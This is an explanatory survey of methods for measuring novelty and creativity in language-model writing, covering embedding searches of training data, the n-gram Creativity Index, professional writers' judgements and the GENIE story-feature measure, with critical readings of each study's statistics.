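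*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) points out that hubs appear in the results of many unrelated searches. In a novelty test, a hub in the corpus can make many different outputs look derivative. It also takes up one of the 100 places on the candidate list. ColBERTv2 may rank the hub lower after comparing individual tokens, but it can't recover the passage the hub displaced. A hub can't displace a chunk that the output copies exactly, since nothing is closer to a text than the text itself, but it can displace the source of a loose paraphrase.

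### Is cosine similarity arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that the angles between embeddings may not mean anything. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that this can happen in one class of simple linear models, the kind used to recommend films. Such a model represents each viewer and each film as a list of numbers, and predicts how much a viewer will like a film by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

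Two films with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0 because the embeddings are at right angles. Multiplying the first entry of every film's embedding by 10 and dividing the first entry of every viewer's embedding by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, because the two changes cancel out. But the films' embeddings are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0.98. If the training procedure does not favor either version, the similarity of the films is arbitrary.

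The proof depends on how the model was trained. Steck and colleagues show that a different, equally common training penalty removes the freedom to stretch entries of the embeddings. For deep networks, they say only that they expect similar problems. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that this freedom also disappears if training keeps every embedding at length 1, because stretching one entry would change the length. Many modern text encoders train on cosines in this way. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already affected their directions.

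This reply deals with the strongest version of the objection, at least for encoders trained in the way Bouhsine describes. It shows that the angles are no longer accidental, but not that they match what readers mean by similarity. For example, an encoder could consistently place two unrelated texts close together because both are written as numbered lists.

Dividing by the human median corrects only some of these problems. It removes much of the inflation in similarity for long passages if human and model texts are both affected. If the search has more trouble with one kind of writing, such as chatty explanations, and the human texts contain little of it, the bias stays in the score. The size of the ratio also depends on the encoder. If unrelated texts have a similarity of 0.85, human texts 0.90 and a model's texts 0.95 (again, invented numbers), the ratio is 1.06. That looks like a small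 difference, but the model is twice as far above the 0.85 floor as the humans are. The calibrated score is therefore better for ranking models than for saying that one is 6% or 20% less novel than people.

### What the SmolLM models took from their training text

For open-ended writing, Davydov and colleagues used 1,210 human documents, made up of Reddit text and scientific papers from a dataset that Hugging Face had not used for training. In one condition, a model received the first 1,000 tokens of a document and continued it. In the other, it received no context, except that some instruction-tuned models received the request "Generate a text".

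Without context, the models' text was closer to the corpus than human writing was, even in pieces of 500 tokens, which is more than a page. Earlier studies had found reuse only over much shorter spans because they counted shared word sequences, which drop off quickly with length since changing one word breaks a sequence. The gap between models and humans narrowed as the pieces got longer. When the models continued a human-written opening, SmolLM's text was about as novel as human writing and SmolLM2's slightly less so. This novelty was partly due to the openings, which supplied a thousand tokens of human-written subject matter.

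The term "reuse" overstates what the search detects, which is similarity in meaning. Two essays on photosynthesis can be very similar in meaning even if neither writer has seen the other's, and a model trained on a thousand such essays may generate one that resembles all of them. Davydov and colleagues warn against using the scores to identify memorized content or to make claims about copyright.

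The results also varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models' correct solutions were about as close to the corpus as the reference solutions, which is unsurprising when there is often only one sensible way to solve a problem. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, most models' correct answers were further from the corpus than the human answers. On a rewriting task, SmolLM was near the human level and the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models were more novel. The human baseline for this task was the Reddit and science text, because the task's reference answers came from a language model. Each task has its own human baseline, so differences between tasks can come from the human text as well as from the models' output.

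Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, increased novelty for SmolLM2 on all three tasks, but for the older SmolLM models the increase was clear only on TruthfulQA. Davydov and colleagues suggest that the tuned models learn to explain things in ways that differ from the original training text. Three of their examples, all from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, complicate this explanation. The scores are calibrated similarities, so a lower score means more novel text.

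| Question | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if you swallow gum? | 4.88 | 0.51 |
| How many people are in your family? | 4.18 | 0.52 |
| How long does the slower car take? | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The base model answered the family question by saying it had no comment. The tuned model apologized and said that, as an AI, it has no personal experiences. This reply is common among chatbots, but it counts as highly novel because the developers taught it during instruction tuning and the search covers only the earlier training text. Part of the rise in novelty after tuning may therefore come from reused text that isn't in the reference set. Adding the tuning data to the index would be a simple test of this.

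The two solutions to the car problem use almost the same words. Both halve 60 to get 30 miles per hour, then divide 480 by 30 to get 16 hours. Yet one is scored as less novel than the human solution and the other as more novel. The two differ too little in meaning to explain this, so a score for a single answer deserves little trust. Davydov and colleagues present their scores as a way to compare whole distributions of outputs.

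They also report that smaller models are more novel than larger ones, and suggest that larger models memorize more. The result holds for SmolLM2 on mathematics and TruthfulQA, but in writing without context, their significance tests strongly indicate the opposite for the SmolLM2 base models. On the mathematics problems, the smaller base model got 40 right and the larger one 394, so they have few correctly answered problems in common.

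### Keeping mistakes out

Those counts matter because only correct answers entered the comparison. Without a filter, a model that mostly wrote gibberish could be rated the most novel. For the rewriting task, where no single answer is correct, a rewrite had to share a minimum amount of wording with the reference version. For open-ended writing, the researchers read 50 texts from each SmolLM2 model and removed the incoherent ones, which numbered from zero to eight per model. Removing them did not change the pattern of results.

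The filter is necessary but imperfect. The reference answer to the gum question is that the gum will pass through your digestive system. The base model's answer, that swallowing gum is not harmful, agrees with this. The tuned model's answer was that gum can cause a blockage and should be avoided, which is close to the opposite advice, yet the filter accepted it as correct. An answer can be unusual because it leans towards a mistake.

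TruthfulQA lists several acceptable answers to each question, so Davydov and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different, longer answer as the human baseline. Tuned models still produced more novel text than base models, but the two tuned SmolLM2 models switched order, so small differences between models depend on which human answers are used as the baseline.

### One labeller and 149 pairs

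To test whether the scores match human intuition, Davydov and colleagues took the 149 TruthfulQA questions that both the base and tuned versions of the larger SmolLM2 had answered correctly. For each question, one person read the two answers in random order, without knowing which model had written which, and chose the more novel or creative one. The person's choice agreed with the score in 124 of the 149 pairs (83.22%).

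That is well above the 50% expected from guessing. But every pair set a base model against a tuned one, and their styles differ enough to identify them even with the names hidden. In the published examples from this question set, the base model replies in four or five words and the tuned model in two full sentences with an explanation. A labeller who preferred the fuller answer would choose the tuned model nearly every time. The score usually favors the tuned model too, and if it did so in 85% of pairs, this labeller would agree with it about 85% of the time without considering novelty.

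The alternate uses studies had a similar problem, because adding explanations to an idea raised its automatic originality score. A more informative test here would need pairs of answers from the same model, matched for length, and more than one labeller.

The labeller also judged a different kind of novelty from the one the search measures. No person can know whether an answer has a close match somewhere in a training corpus, so the labeller could only compare it with what they had read. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that the two notions of novelty are fundamentally different and "not guaranteed to agree in other domains or models". The 83% is therefore weak evidence that the score tracks perceived novelty, even on TruthfulQA.

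### When the training data are secret

The developers of the best-known models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't run this test on them. Researchers can keep studying models whose data are public. Davydov and colleagues propose OLMo, another open family that includes larger models than the ones they tested. The results would show how reuse changes with size, although a company's secret data and training methods may differ in ways that affect reuse.

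Researchers who can't search the training corpus can search a substitute, such as the public web. A close match shows that the output isn't new compared with the web, whether or not the model saw that page. If there is no match, the model may still have learned the passage from a licensed book or a private collection. Other methods guess whether a model saw a particular text in training, but they need a suspect text to test, so they can't establish that the corpus contained nothing similar to the output.

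Calibration also gets harder, because the human-written baseline must be absent from the training data. If the corpus is secret, the safest baseline is probably text that people wrote after the developer finished collecting data. Even if the corpus is open, leaving out a dataset doesn't guarantee that its contents are absent, because websites often quote Reddit posts and scientific papers. Any overlap would raise the baseline's similarity to the corpus and make the models look more novel by comparison.

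The developer could also run the search in-house and publish only the scores. Outsiders would learn how close the outputs come to the training text without seeing it, but they would have to trust the developer's choice of encoder, corpus and human baseline, or have an auditor check them.

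## Word overlap with the web, tested by professional writers

The SmolLM search matched passages by meaning, but an older and simpler approach looks for the same words in the same order. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the end of the street" is a 5-gram. A text's n-gram novelty is the degree to which its n-grams are absent or rare in a reference corpus. This is easier to check than an embedding distance, because anyone with the corpus can look up the n-gram.

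Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, based a score called the Creativity Index on this idea. They suspected that much of the apparent creativity of language models comes from people whose writing is on the web. If so, it should be possible to rebuild a good part of a model's text from snippets of web pages, and harder to do the same with Hemingway's.

### Counting the uncovered words

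Choose a minimum length L. A word counts as covered if it belongs to any run of at least L words that also occurs in the corpus. The share of words left uncovered is the text's L-uniqueness, written uniq(L). The index adds up this share for eight minimum lengths:

Creativity Index = uniq(5) + uniq(6) + … + uniq(12)

The maximum score is therefore 8, though some later papers rescale the score to run from 0 to 1. Lu and colleagues chose this range because nearly every word is covered at the short end and hardly any at the long end, whoever wrote the text.

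Take the twelve-word sentence "He walked to the end of the street and fed the moon". Suppose that the corpus contains the first eight words as a run, and also "the end of the street and", but no other run of five or more words from the sentence apart from pieces of these two. (These matches are invented.)

| Minimum length L | Covered words | Uncovered share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | the first nine | 3/12 = 0.25 |
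| 7 and 8 | the first eight | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| 9 to 12 | none | 1 |

The index is 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.33 + 4 × 1 = 5.17, or 0.65 of the maximum. A reader would notice only "fed the moon", which rightly stays uncovered at every length. But "He walked to the end of the street and brick the Thursday" also scores 5.17 if its ending has no match either. Replacing "walked" with "strolled" raises the score to 6.83 if the corpus has no matching run containing "strolled", although the meaning hardly changes.

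### How DJ Search finds the matches

A program called DJ Search looks for the matches. Our sentence contains 36 runs of five or more words, and a text of 250 words contains 30,381, so looking up each one would be slow. DJ Search skips most of them because if a run occurs in the corpus, so does every shorter run inside it, and if a run is missing, so is every longer run that contains it.

The program starts with the first five words and adds the next word each time it finds a match. When it finds no match, it drops a word from the front and continues. In our sentence, it matches "He walked to the end of the street", fails when it adds "and", and drops three words from the front before it finds "the end of the street and". The whole sentence takes 13 lookups instead of 36, and a text of 250 words never takes more than 500 lookups. Lu and colleagues searched RedPajama, a collection of 900 million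 web documents, using a tool called Infini-gram that does each lookup in milliseconds.

If there is no exact match, DJ Search can look for a close paraphrase. It uses embeddings of single words, so the distance between any two words in the vocabulary needs calculating only once. It compares passages using a simplified form of Word Mover's Distance, which leaves out words such as "the" and "of", pairs each remaining word with the closest word in the other passage, and averages the cosine distances.

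In "strolled to the end of the road" and "walked to the end of the street", the closest pairs are "strolled" and "walked", "road" and "street", and "end" with itself. If their distances are 0.03, 0.06 and 0 (again, invented numbers), the average is 0.03. If "frozen" is added before "end" in the second passage, matching each word in the first passage to its closest word in the second still gives an average of 0.03. Matching in the other direction has to include "frozen", and if its closest word is 0.51 away, the average rises to 0.15. DJ Search uses the larger average, so a passage can't match merely because it contains all the other's words. Lu and colleagues give their threshold as 0.95, which makes sense only as a minimum similarity, equivalent to a distance of at most 0.05.

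The method ignores word order, so the distance between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" is 0. To save time, it also compares a text only with documents found by a keyword search, so it may miss a paraphrase in a document with quite different vocabulary. The next section discusses how paraphrase affects the index.

### Published authors against the models of 2024

Lu and colleagues took 100 excerpts each from novels, modern poems and famous speeches, and had five models write their own versions from an opening sentence or line. The models were GPT-3, ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and OLMo Instruct, all now long outdated. When only exact matches counted, the human writers scored 52.2% higher than the models on novels, 31.1% higher on poems and 115.3% higher on speeches, an average of 66.2%. Counting paraphrases as well widened the gap on novels to 102.5%. Telling ChatGPT to be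 bold and creative made no significant difference.

A famous speech would normally score 0, because the web is full of copies of it. For texts older than the corpus, Lu and colleagues therefore removed every document that seemed to copy, quote or cite the text. As a result, these texts were compared with a slightly smaller corpus than the models' texts were. The novels came out after the corpus and needed no such filter, so 52.2% is probably the least biased of the three figures. It still compares the models only with professional writers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that plenty of human writing is mediocre and unoriginal, and they left that kind out.

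Newer models are harder to score fairly. GPT-4 had learned from newer web pages and private data that RedPajama lacks, which would inflate its score. Lu and colleagues instead compared its writing with text from three other models, and human novelists scored 30.3% higher. But that tests whether GPT-4 writes like other language models, which heavily favors people. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, used the index on 17 models and warn that a later release date may itself be an advantage. If scores rise from one generation of models to the next, some of the rise may come from the corpus getting older.

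The choice of corpus may also explain why two studies got opposite results. Lu and colleagues found that training models on human preferences lowered their index by 30.1%, while Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found that similar training raised the n-gram novelty of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they searched the model's own training data instead of the general web. The instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models, which the previous section compared with their own corpus, also scored as more novel.

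More worrying for the index is a test of whether it can pick out original ideas. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, used it on pairs of text collections, one creative and one less so, with these average scores on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Texts | More creative set | Less creative set |
|---|---|---|
| Story plots: human or machine | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Solutions to practical problems: unconventional or conventional | 0.76 | 0.75 |
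| Introductions to research papers: accepted or rejected | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The index separated only the plots, which the researchers had labelled by who wrote them. The size of that difference also depends on the settings. With one reference corpus, the human plots scored 0.22 higher when the index counted runs of five words or more, and 0.09 higher when the researchers averaged over minimum lengths from 5 to 11 words. The original paper promotes the index as a detector of machine-written text, and the index outperformed an established detector. It may be better at identifying who wrote a text than at identifying new ideas.

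### What the writers judged

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge wording directly, to test whether rare wording goes with creativity. They recruited many of the writers through leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, and paid each about $100 to read ten passages closely, which took two to three hours. The main study used 50 passages of roughly 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction and 50 that OLMo and its larger successor OLMo-2 wrote from one-sentence summaries of the same passages. Three writers read each passage.

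The researchers cut the passages into short expressions, mostly at punctuation marks, and highlighted about half of them. The writers answered three questions about each highlighted expression: whether it made sense on its own, fitted its context, and was novel, meaning unusual, surprising or original. An expression counted as creative only if the answer to all three was yes. The writers could also highlight other expressions they found creative. The study and a small follow-up on newer models produced 8,618 judgements in total.

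Saakyan and colleagues didn't use the Creativity Index to measure novelty here, but a related quantity based on the models' own training text. For each word in an expression, they found the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus, and calculated how often that run continues with this particular word. They then combined these probabilities into a perplexity, the inverse of their geometric mean:

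perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the probabilities for "fed", "the" and "moon" are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.0002. Their product is one in a million, so the perplexity is the cube root of a million, or 100. If the last word is instead "dog", with a probability of 0.025, the perplexity is 20. A higher perplexity means the wording is rarer in the corpus.

The writers were more likely to call rarer expressions creative. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of an expression being called creative by 1.96, after adjusting for differences between the writers, the topics, and the human and machine sources. Such an increase would raise a 5% chance to about 9%.

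The design may have inflated this figure. The researchers highlighted the half of the expressions with the larger share of unseen n-grams, and the writers had to judge those. An expression from the other half counted as creative only if a writer volunteered it. People point out less on their own than when asked, and that alone would make familiar wording look less creative.

### Nine per cent of what?

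Professional writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be not creative about 91% of the time, a result that Saakyan and colleagues put in their abstract. The figure is less damaging to n-gram novelty than it sounds, because almost nothing in a passage of fiction is creative by their definition. The writers called an expression novel in only 7% of the original judgements, so a program that picked expressions at random would have been wrong about 93% of the time.

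The 91% comes from an enlarged set of roughly 15,700 judgements, which includes the expressions that the researchers hadn't highlighted. The share of creative verdicts in this set seems to have been nearer 5%. If so, the top-scoring quarter would be 95% uncreative under a useless measure. It would still be 80% uncreative under a perfect one, because there are only enough creative verdicts to fill a fifth of that quarter. A result of 91% is therefore closer to useless than to perfect, but far from the total failure it seems to be at first.

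The writers also disagreed about what was creative, so no score could have matched all of them. The top quarter contained 1,384 different expressions, and 79% of them were not judged creative by any writer. The remaining 290 or so received about 350 favourable verdicts in total, so only one writer judged most of them creative. Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement of 0.78 on novelty, using a version of kappa that sets chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at 50%. They had reason to use it, because ordinary kappa is unreliable when one answer is rare. But a kappa of 0.78 on that version means that two writers agreed 89% of the time, and two people who each said "novel" at random 7% of the time would agree 87% of the time.

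The measure's failure to detect some creative expressions is harder to justify. A quarter of the creative expressions scored below average for novelty, and 8% scored in the bottom quarter. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional distance. Another was "you're the ugliest woman I've ever seen", which appears abruptly in an innocuous description of a date. Both use ordinary words and depend on the preceding text for their effect, which can't be detected by counting word sequences within the expression.

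### Rare wording that doesn't fit

The expressions at the other end had very rare wording and made little sense. OLMo-2 wrote "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust", and a writer objected to the mixed metaphor. The researchers give "stitched the frayed edges of cloaks and ragged seams of fear" as an example of nonsense. In the follow-up study, GPT-5 had someone say the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The instructions to the writers had used a similar image, tables that seem to grow heavier when a woman walks in, as an example of good novelty. A human author wrote one of the published examples of failed novelty.

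For the human passages as a whole, though, rare wording was no more likely to be out of place than common wording. By contrast, Saakyan and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation more novelty cut the odds that a model's expression fitted its context by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. These estimates exclude expressions that made no sense even on their own. At average novelty, OLMo-2's expressions were more likely to fit than those from the *New Yorker*, but this advantage disappeared at a little under one standard deviation above average.

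This is probably because people and models arrive at rare wording in different ways. A novelist usually writes an odd phrase because it serves the scene, and deletes it if it doesn't work. A language model picks each word at random, weighted by probability. Sometimes it picks an unlikely word that serves no purpose in the story, and then it has to continue from there. Padmakumar and colleagues tested something close to this by raising OLMo's temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. N-gram novelty kept rising with temperature, but beyond a certain point the quality of the text, as judged by GPT-4o, fell.

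That experiment supports the explanation without proving it, because Saakyan and colleagues kept the temperature fixed. Selection also matters, since the human passages had been revised, edited and accepted by one of the most competitive magazines in the world, while the researchers discarded model passages mostly for being the wrong length or ignoring the instructions. Unpublished first drafts by people might well show the same decline.

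To keep nonsense from scoring highly, Padmakumar and colleagues take the harmonic mean of n-gram novelty and a quality rating. Like Kim and Runco's formula, this gives zero if either part is zero. The untuned OLMo and Pythia models scored lower on average than the reference texts supplied with the three tasks (story endings, lines of poetry and practical problems). The method relies on the quality rating to identify nonsense, and that rating again comes from a language model.

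In the follow-up study, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five passages each. For both models, the odds that an expression was creative were about half those for human writing, similar to the result for the OLMo models. Novelty again seemed to be associated with poorer fit, but with so few passages the effect was not statistically significant. The models' training data is also secret, so the researchers could only estimate how rare the wording was.

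### A judge and a detector

A language model that reads the passage might find novelty that counting word sequences misses. Saakyan and colleagues asked several models to find the expressions that the writers had called novel. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of a model's picks that were right with the share of the writers' picks that it found. A perfect match scores 100. GPT-5 scored about 41, and random picks about 10. GPT-5 was much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, scoring 13.5 against 2.3 for random picks.

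They then tried GPT-5 on different material. In 450 comparisons, expert writers chose between two imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. The experts were more likely to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more novel expressions per word, with an odds ratio of 1.88 per standard deviation. The Creativity Index also predicted their choices, with an odds ratio of 1.66.

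Saakyan and colleagues conclude that the judge matches expert preferences better than the index, but the evidence for this is thin. The statistical model using the judge scored 471.2 on a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, and the one using the index scored 473.1, a difference too small to decide much. When both were in the same model, neither had a clear effect of its own. (The paper gives p = 0.010 for the judge in that combined model, but the confidence interval includes zero, so this is probably a misprint for 0.10.) The comparisons also share a weakness with the SmolLM labelling test. Each one compared a person's writing with a machine's, so if the experts generally preferred the person's, anything that recognizes human writing would predict their choices.

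The study's test with an AI detector doesn't settle this worry. The researchers ran the passages through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and found that its scores did not predict which expressions the writers would call creative. But Pangram gave every machine-written passage a score of 100%, so only the human passages varied in score, and the number of judgements suggests that the analysis covered only those. The result therefore shows only that human passages that sounded slightly more machine-like were no less creative than the rest. The lower odds for all four models suggest that the difference between human and machine writing does matter to creativity.

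Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, report less favorable results for both methods. They collected ratings of 100 stories written by Reddit users and 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The correlation between the Creativity Index and rated creativity was only 0.07. Their LLM judge, Llama 3.3, gave all 100 machine-written stories full marks for creativity, while the human readers' ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

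This judge was an older and weaker model than GPT-5, and giving a whole story a single score is a cruder task than GPT-5's search for particular phrases. The test of the index also has weaknesses. Each story got only 2.2 ratings on average, mostly from people without special training in literature, so the ratings must be noisy. The stories were available in English and Italian, and 105 of the 115 raters were native Italian speakers. Anyone who read the Italian version was judging the plot and a machine translation, not the English word sequences that the index counted.

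## Distance from other stories written to the same prompt

If a hundred people write a story from the same prompt, such as one about an alien and a rainforest, the other ninety-nine stories are a natural comparison set for each one. Whatever most of the stories share is probably what the prompt tends to bring out. The usual score is the average cosine distance between a story's embedding and those of the others, with each story embedded whole. A higher average means a less typical story.

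We can't tell from an average distance whether a story is less typical because of an odd plot, an unusual narrator or just long sentences. *GENIE* (2026), by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and New York University, changed one thing about a story at a time and recorded how much several novelty scores moved. The scores included the researchers' own new measure, also called GENIE.

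### The same questions for every story

GENIE scores a story separately on six features: characters, perspective, plot, setting, style and "social atmosphere" (the relationships between the characters). For each prompt, a language model writes roughly 17 questions, such as "From whose perspective is the story told?", and assigns each to a feature. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B, answers the questions for every story in as few words as possible, replacing names with descriptions, so that a whale called Aurora becomes "the baby whale". It then compares the answers in pairs on a four-point scale, from completely different to interchangeable.

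novelty on one question = average dissimilarity between the new story's answer and each reference story's answer

novelty on one feature = average over the questions assigned to that feature

Suppose nine of ten reference stories have an outside narrator and the alien narrates the tenth. If different answers count as 1 and interchangeable answers as 0, a new story narrated by the alien scores 0.9 on this question, and one with an outside narrator scores 0.1.

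In one of the paper's examples, an alien botanist called Zorvath studies the Amazon from a spaceship disguised as a kapok tree. The story scores 0.34 for setting, since its rainforest is lush, green and full of species, like most rainforests in fiction. It scores 0.85 for characters, which seems high for a story about an alien who grows fond of the forest and decides to protect it. The questions used for scoring may explain part of this. How the alien changes can be described in many more ways than who tells the story, so two answers about character will seldom match closely. It is safer to compare Zorvath's 0.85 with other stories' scores for characters than with his own story's 0.34 for setting.

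The reference set consists of 3,404 stories that 21 language models wrote to 50 prompts, or about 68 per prompt. It has no human stories, so a plot that is overused by people but rare among models would score as novel. GENIE also averages over the whole set, so, like any mean distance, it is a poor test for copying.

### One change at a time

For the editing test, the researchers took 100 stories written by language models. One model proposed three alternatives for each feature of each story, and another rewrote the story to fit each one, instructed to change as little else as possible. One proposal changed a grocery store to a river barge market in an alternate 1800s. Another had a colony of jellyfish narrate a scientist's story. The researchers also had each story paraphrased three times without changing its content. After discarding 206 faulty edits, they had 1,594 edited stories and 300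 paraphrases.

A score that measures new content should change when the plot changes, but not when only the wording does. The table gives effect sizes (Cohen's *d*), where 0 means no average change and a positive number means the edited stories scored as more novel.

| What changed | GENIE | Cosine distance | Creativity Index | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.05 |
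| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.17 | −0.19 |
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.43 | 0.07 |
| Wording only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 1.25 |

The GENIE column shows the score for the feature the rewrite changed, except in the last row, where it shows the average of all six features. The Creativity Index, which counts words outside any matching run, used the same 3,404 stories as its corpus here instead of the web. The compression ratio depends on how well a file-compression program shrinks the collection with and without the new story.

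The published figures fit a version of *d* that divides the average shift in a score by the standard deviation of the shifts, so *d* depends on how consistent the shifts are as well as how large. If the shifts are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.22 means that a new plot raises the cosine distance for about 59% of stories, and a *d* of 0.45 that a paraphrase raises it for about 67%. For GENIE, a *d* of 0.71 would imply that about 76% of new plots raised the plot score, close to the 77% reported in the paper.

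### How a paraphrase can count as no change

*GENIE* describes cosine distance as robust to paraphrase, even though paraphrasing a story has twice the effect size of giving it a new plot. The claim is based on an equivalence test, which uses a different criterion from effect size.

An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference because there is too little data. An equivalence test checks whether the average shift lies within a margin, set in advance, that is small enough to ignore. The researchers set the margin at a fifth of the standard deviation of the original stories' scores. They ran two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise larger than the margin and the other to rule out an equally large fall.

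Suppose the original cosine scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 (the paper doesn't give the real value), so the margin is 0.01. Paraphrasing raises the scores by 0.006 on average, with a spread of 0.013. The shift is inside the margin, so paraphrases count as equivalent to the originals, yet *d* is 0.006/0.013, or about 0.46. A new plot raises the scores by 0.010 on average, but some go up a lot and others go down, so the spread is 0.05 and *d* is only 0.20.

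These numbers are close to the real ones, except for the standard deviation of the originals. The paper rounds both average shifts to 0.01, but the effect sizes imply a shift of about 0.010 for a new plot and between 0.005 and 0.007 for a paraphrase. A new plot therefore moved cosine distance further on average than a paraphrase did, but much less reliably.

Cosine distance is therefore "robust" in the sense that a paraphrase would hardly change a story's place in a ranking. But this is a lenient standard. The compression ratio also meets it, with a *d* of 1.25, even though its scores rose more consistently for paraphrases than for any change of content. The researchers applied the test only to paraphrases, but a shift of 0.010 from a new plot would also look small by the same standard. Cosine distance passes partly because it changes so little whatever is altered in a story. If one set of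 stories averages 0.01 higher than another, we can't tell whether its plots or its sentences are less typical.

### Style counted as content

A new style raised cosine distance by 0.05 on average, about five times as much as a new plot. The plot edits had this small effect even though they often changed characters and settings as well. Three of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged that only 22% of the plot edits left the rest of the story largely alone, compared with 67% of the style edits. However, the style result depends on the researchers' decision to drop 167 of the 300 style rewrites, mostly because the new versions were logs, reports or poems rather than prose stories.

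This is probably because style affects every sentence. A story retold as a feverish folktale has different words from beginning to end. If the temple turns out to be a prison, most of the story can still be about explorers, torches and stone corridors, so an encoder that reduces the whole text to one list of numbers may place it very close to the version without that twist.

A novelty score can reasonably include style, since readers care about a new voice even when the story is familiar. GENIE has a separate score for this. But because cosine distance also reflects style, a rise in it is not by itself evidence of new ideas.

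The same thing happens with much shorter texts. *AI is Misled by GenAI* reworded seven language models' answers to a version of the alternate uses task, making them less verbose while keeping the ideas. Across four automatic scorers, the models' median lead in originality over 30 people fell from 1.46 standard deviations to 0.80. More than half of the lead remained, so it probably wasn't all due to style.

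The Creativity Index rose more for a paraphrase (1.29) than for a new plot (0.93), as the earlier "strolled" example would suggest. Rewording the most common story in the collection could therefore raise the score more than keeping its stock phrases and writing a better ending. This is appropriate for a measure of fresh wording, but it means the index alone cannot show that a story's ideas are new.

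In the same test, a classifier from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that groups answers serving the same purpose, also reacted more to paraphrases (0.69) than to new plots (0.30). LitBench's model, trained on readers' preferences between stories, rated every kind of rewrite below the original, with effects from −0.33 for plot to −1.53 for style. The researchers found many of the rewrites forced, including one with canned goods as a collective narrator. The lower ratings therefore probably reflect damage to the prose, and a score based on readers' preferences can fall even as a story's novelty rises.

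### A test on home ground

GENIE did best in a test that its makers designed around its six features. GPT-4.1 mini wrote GENIE's questions and also did the rewriting. If a model deliberately changes the setting, a measure that uses questions about the setting should show a difference. The test shows that GENIE works as intended, which isn't trivial, but it couldn't have revealed a kind of novelty outside those six features.

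GENIE also depends on Qwen's judgement of whether two answers are alike. Four paid annotators checked 3,000 pairs of answers, with two judging each pair. Their agreement with each other was 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, and Qwen's agreement with their average was 0.66. Qwen did well on perspective (0.83) and worse on plot (0.55), where the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.44. GENIE's most valuable advantage over cosine distance is detecting new plots, but plot is one of the features on which people agree least about what counts as similar.

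The scores also depend on the length limit set for Qwen's answers. Removing the limit lowered the plot scores by an effect size of 0.90, a larger effect than that of a new plot. The order of the stories was steadier. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.61 for plot, so roughly one pair in five changed places.

No readers judged whether the edited stories seemed more original than the first versions. The proposed changes were meant to differ from the original, not to be rare, and some may well have replaced an unusual element with a common one, so a drop in the score after an edit is not always an error.

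The researchers then used GENIE to test four techniques for making a model's stories less predictable. The largest average gain on any feature was 0.04, compared with 0.35 for a deliberate change of perspective. The 0.04 gain came from verbalized sampling, in which a model lists several answers with their probabilities. Its stories averaged 98 words, compared with 488 for the reference stories, so even this small gain may partly reflect their shorter length.

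### Three kinds of score for the same answers

*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. Its technique alternates between ten system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. With this technique, an LLM judge's average novelty rating rose from 1.00 to 3.34 on a five-point scale. Such a rise is much easier to achieve than a high GENIE score, because the judge compared each answer with ten ordinary answers by the same model to the same prompt, whereas GENIE compares it with answers from 21 models.

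To see whether such results depend on the kind of score, Chen and colleagues compared three of them on 58,090 answers. The answers came from three small open models, four sets of tasks and five ways of sampling, which makes 60 combinations. The tasks included stories and poems, but also open questions and mathematics problems. Every score used the same ten reference answers:

- The embedding score was the cosine distance to the nearest reference answer.
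- The n-gram score was the Creativity Index, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- The LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read the references and rated the new answer from 1 to 5.

The correlations between the novelty scores were as follows.

| Scores compared | Averages for the 60 combinations | All single answers | Ten answers to one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embeddings | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Judge and n-grams | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
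| Embeddings and n-grams | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The three scores mostly agree on which models and sampling methods produce novel answers, but they agree far less on which of ten answers to one prompt is the most novel, which a writer choosing among ten drafts would want to know.

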